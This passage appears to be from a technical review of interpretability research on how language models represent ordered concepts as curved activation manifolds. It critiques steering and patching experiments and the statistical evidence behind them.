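The study also traced how later parts of the network use the curve. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, with a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width. These heads then attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the combined outputs of several heads with different offsets can distinguish the two. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary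 based on the average activations predicted line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91.

The researchers also tested a prediction of this account by changing the prompt. In records of code changes, the characters "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to them. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, these heads attended to it and the model no longer favoured a line break. Most of 180 other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect, and the pairs that disrupted the line-break prediction mostly resembled code. Because the researchers changed the input instead of editing the activations directly, the result cannot be an artefact of an unnatural activation.

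T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes a partial reproduction in open models. It used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters, and compared how often each model predicted a line break in the right place with how well a linear probe recovered the character count.

| Model | Correct line breaks | R² of the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 family | 12–20% | 0.36 (one model) |
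| Pythia-160M | 36% | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (family) | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 |

All the models except GPT-2 had smooth, ordered curves, but how well the probe worked did not reliably predict behaviour. The two Pythia models had almost the same R², yet the larger one placed far more line breaks correctly. The signal was also strongest between layers 3 and 18, later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Every line had the same maximum width, so the character count determined the number of characters remaining, and the probes could not show which of the two a model represents. T-Tech ran no interventions, so it reproduced the curve but not the evidence for its role in line-breaking.

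### Fitting one curve to activations and another to answers

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the shape of the activations with the shape of the answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple additions with weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, and proceeded as follows:

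1. Group the prompts by correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both belong to Wednesday.
2. Reduce the activations to 64 principal components and average them within each group to get one centroid per answer.
3. Fit a cubic spline through the centroids. This is a smooth curve made of cubic polynomials that join without a kink. For weekdays and months, it closes into a loop.
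4. Average the answer probabilities within each group too, with one extra category for all other tokens. Take the square root of each probability, which turns Hellinger distance into ordinary distance up to a constant factor, and fit a second spline.
5. Measure distances along both curves for many pairs of points and correlate them.

The answers for weekdays also formed a loop, because the model gave most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to its neighbours. The table shows the results, including those of the two interventions described below.

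| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 49 | 84 | 48 | 909 |
| Correlation with behavioural distance, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with behavioural distance, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Deviation from natural answers, steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Deviation from natural answers, straight-line steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
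| R² of paths recovered from behaviour | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| R² of straight lines | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude from the correlations that the two curves have approximately the same geometry, up to a constant factor. They chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the answer. That choice also makes a match less surprising, because activations four layers before the output should already closely reflect the answer.

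### Why the correlations are so high

The correlations along the curves are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two curves through the same points in the same order tend to have correlated distances. Suppose five answers lie at positions 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6 along one curve and at 0, 2, 3, 5 and 6 along the other. The steps between neighbouring answers are 1, 2, 1, 2 on the first curve and 2, 1, 2, 1 on the second. Although the long and short steps are reversed, the ten pairwise distances correlate at 0.875, because answers that are far apart on one curve are also far apart on the other. With 91 answers, one for each age in the study, the same alternating steps give a correlation of 0.9998.

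Wurgaft and colleagues partly address this problem by leaving out pairs on the same stretch of curve when they add points between centroids, because these pairs would inflate the correlation. But along an open curve, such as those for letters and ages, every distance is a sum of the same few steps, so the remaining pairs have the same problem.

Even activations with no order could produce the pattern in the table. If the centroid for each age were a random point in 64 dimensions, all the centroids would be about equally far apart, so a curve through them in order of age would have steps of similar length. Distances along the curve would then grow almost in proportion to the difference in age, while straight-line distances would be unrelated to it. The real activations do form a smooth curve when plotted, but the correlation of 0.999 doesn't establish this. A control could shuffle the ages,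 use the same shuffled order for both curves, and recompute the correlation. If it stayed near 0.999, it would mostly be a result of the method.

The comparison with straight lines is also uneven, because the behavioural distances are measured along a curve in both cases. Suppose that a model gives the correct weekday a probability of 90% and each neighbouring day 5%. The direct Hellinger distance between its answers is 0.76 for days one apart, 0.97 for days two apart and 1.00 for days three apart. By this measure, Thursday is hardly more different from Monday than Wednesday is. The distance along the curve is much longer for Thursday only because the path passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. The curve distance therefore reflects the order of the answers more than how different any two of them are.

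The lower correlation for months shows that the method doesn't guarantee a value close to 1. Still, the correlations mainly support the claim that both sets of centroids can be joined in calendar, alphabetical or numerical order.

### Steering along the curve

The steering experiments do not depend on these correlations. For up to 50 pairs of answers per task, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one centroid to the other in 50 steps, once along the spline and once along a straight line. They averaged the resulting probabilities over 16 prompts. Along the spline from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, probability often jumped between answers that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any weekday.

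To measure how natural the answers were, the researchers used the Bhattacharyya distance between the steered probabilities p and the nearest point q on the behavioural curve:

D = −ln Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

They added up this distance over the 50 steps, and the total was 2.6 to 3.0 times as large for straight lines as for the curve, or 2.8 times on average. The distances themselves vary widely between tasks. For weekdays, the average per step is about 0.007 along the curve and 0.019 along a straight line, which correspond to fairly small Hellinger distances of roughly 0.08 and 0.14. For ages, the corresponding Hellinger distances are about 0.31 and 0.49, so even steering along the curve produced answers well away from the natural ones.

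Straight-line steering also replaced the whole activation, while steering along the curve replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest from the base prompt. This difference could account for part of the gap, but probably not in every task. The 49 weekday prompts can differ in at most 48 directions, and the 48 letter prompts in at most 47. If the components come only from the prompts in the table, they contain every difference between the prompts in these two tasks, and replacing the rest would change nothing. The ratios for these tasks were still 2.7 and 2.9, so the main result seems to hold without this difference. Using the same 64 components for both methods would show whether it matters for months and ages.

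The jumps along straight lines suggest that the readout depends on directions outside the plane of the circle as well as those within it. If the activations lay on a perfect circle and each day's score depended only on how far the activation pointed towards that day, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would still pass the directions of Tuesday and Wednesday. Each would become the most likely answer in turn, though with less confidence. If every weekday also had a direction of its own outside the plane, the midpoint would contain half of Monday's and half of Thursday's, but none of Tuesday's or Wednesday's.

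It is less clear that the smooth curve itself matters. A small change to an activation usually has a small effect on the output, so a path that stays near natural activations should give nearly natural answers. The spline for ages passes through 91 centroids and is never far from one, so a path of short straight segments through the same centroids might do just as well. The deviation score also would not detect answers in the wrong order, because it compares each step with the nearest point anywhere on the behavioural curve. The order is visible only in the plots of individual paths.

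### Working back from the answers

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 points along the behavioural curve between two answers, then searched for a path of activations that would produce the probabilities at those points. This extends the idea behind the pullback metric from small steps to whole paths. The search started from the straight line between the centroids, so the activation curve was not built into the starting point.

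In all four tasks, the search found paths that were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were. Their R² values ranged from 0.47 for ages to 0.78 for letters, where 1 would mean that a path lay exactly on the curve. The search therefore recovered the curve only partially, as one would expect if different activations can give the same answer. To guard against this in three of the tasks, the researchers penalised activations of unusual length, which the search could otherwise have used as a shortcut. R² measures only the few directions in which the curve extends, so a path could differ from the curve in other directions without getting a lower score.

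These results are harder to explain as an artefact of the method than the correlations are, because the search had no information about the activations between the two endpoints. They support the claim that the readout of these four concepts favours paths similar to the natural curve, but they don't show that the curve is the only path that would produce the answers.

### Grids, uncertainty and a video model

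Wurgaft and colleagues also tested an arrangement that the model could learn only from the prompt. They assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the 25 squares of a grid and gave the model a list of 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. By the end of the list, the activations formed a curved sheet that reflected the grid. The researchers fitted a smooth surface to the centroids and steered along it. Moving in one direction changed mainly the predicted row, and moving in the other changed mainly the column. When they steered along straight lines instead, the prediction again jumped between the endpoints.

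Distances along the sheet correlated with behavioural distances at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight lines. The true grid positions served as coordinates for both surfaces, so this correlation has the same weakness as the others. Separate control of rows and columns is better evidence, because an arbitrary surface through the centroids would not obviously allow it.

The larger Llama 3.1 70B was less certain of the answer when adding up to 20 days to a weekday. Activations for larger additions formed more circles, stacked into a shape like a bent cylinder. Steering around a circle kept the weekdays in order in the first three of four groups, with less certain answers in each successive group. Position on the cylinder thus reflects both the answer and the model's confidence in it.

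The last experiment involved a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Distances between car positions along the activation curve correlated with behavioural distances at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. But the "behaviour" here was not the network's output. The researchers computed a probability for each position b from the distance between the activation v and the average activation μ_b for that position:

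p_b ∝ exp(−‖v − μ_b‖ / 0.5)

Both sets of distances therefore come from the same activations, so their correlation is not evidence about behaviour. The same is true of the reverse test in this network. The video frames are real outputs, however, and they differ with the steering path. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight line produced a blurred car that then jumped to its final position. The paper shows this for one path and does not measure it across many.

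Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts are unusually simple. The answers are the concepts themselves, their order is known in advance, and each answer is a single token. It is unclear how to fit a curve to a concept such as flattery or refusal. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of these experiments.

### Side effects on a second property

Leaving the curve can also change a property the researcher did not intend to change. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could read the mean and standard deviation of its prediction directly.

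The researchers kept the standard deviation at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700, and the activations formed a curve. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only for nearby values, so no single direction represented the mean over the whole range. They then steered from the average activation for a mean of 300 towards the one for 700. When they steered along a straight line, the predicted mean reached 500, but the prediction became much wider than intended. Along a spline, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

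The curve alone does not explain this side effect. The logarithm of a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ is −(x − m)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Averaging it for m = 300 and m = 700 gives

−(x − 500)²/(2σ²) + constant,

which is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same σ. If the logits depended linearly on the activation and had exactly this form, the midpoint of the straight line would therefore give the intended prediction, however curved the set of natural activations was. The widening must come from a nonlinear step in the readout or from predictions that are not exactly normal, for example in their tails. Whether a straight path causes side effects thus depends on the readout as well as on the shape.

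The model also makes wide predictions when its activations are left unchanged. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 in the middle of a list, the model's predictions became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. An activation that looks unnatural compared with those for lists from one distribution may therefore resemble those for lists whose distribution has just changed. Whether an activation counts as natural depends on the prompts that researchers use to fit the curve.

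An independent researcher repeated the study and posted the results on an online forum in May 2026. The activations formed the same curves, and straight-line steering again widened the prediction while steering along the spline did not. Two results about probes were less robust, but neither affects the steering result. The researcher could not reproduce how closely interpolated probes matched trained ones, even with the original code, and a drop in the dimensionality of the probes at the last layer disappeared with a different training algorithm. The reproduction used the same model and task, so it makes an error less likely but does not show that the result extends to other concepts. The original study and the one on manifold steering also share several authors, most of them from the company Goodfire.

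Side effects can also occur without any curve, if two properties have similar directions. In 2025, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline studied directions defined by pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel". They reported that shifting words along one direction also affected others, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions. Because the directions overlap, a step along one also moves the activation along the other, as with the interfering concepts that Lu and colleagues studied. The step changes the model's answers about the second property only if the readout uses that direction. Steering along a curve would not remove these side effects, because the two properties overlap in the natural activations too.

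### What an intervention can fail to show

Changing an activation can alter the answer through a route the model does not normally use. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how this can happen when researchers patch a subspace. Suppose a network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x), then computes its output by adding the third coordinate to twice the second. The output is x, and it comes entirely from the third coordinate, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero.

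Suppose a researcher runs the network with x = 0 and patches the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 1. The two activations differ by 1/√2 along this direction, so the patch changes (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, the same as when x = 1. This happens because the patch uses a difference in the first coordinate to change the second, which has a strong effect on the output but never varies in normal runs. Patching either coordinate alone would not have changed the output. The researcher might wrongly conclude from the patch that the network stores x along this direction.

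Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name, and also in factual recall. They called the effect an interpretability illusion. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations most researchers would accept, so a test based on it would reject some correct ones. They also attributed the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Neither objection changes the arithmetic of the small example. The two groups disagree about which cases to call illusions and how often misleading ones occur in practice.

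The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for whatever direction has the desired effect. Wurgaft and colleagues took their steering subspace from the variation among natural activations, so the risk is lower in that experiment. In their reverse test, they did search for activations with a given effect, and the shortcuts they had to penalise may be a similar problem. The subspace for the character counts came from averages of natural activations.

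Even without such a route, an effect shows only that a direction can drive the output. To show that the model normally uses the direction, researchers need to check that activations vary along it in ordinary runs and that removing this variation makes the model worse at the task. Gurnee and colleagues did both for the character count and also identified the attention heads that read it. They warn that removing a subspace can destroy unrelated features that share it, but consider this less likely here because the model uses the subspace at nearly every token. The manifold steering study has no comparable removal test. Its interventions replaced all the main components of the activation at once, so they cannot show which components the model needs for the answer.

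An intervention that has no effect is also ambiguous. The model may have a copy of the information elsewhere, or it may already have read it in an earlier layer, as Huang and Chang suggest for the object patches in their counting experiment.
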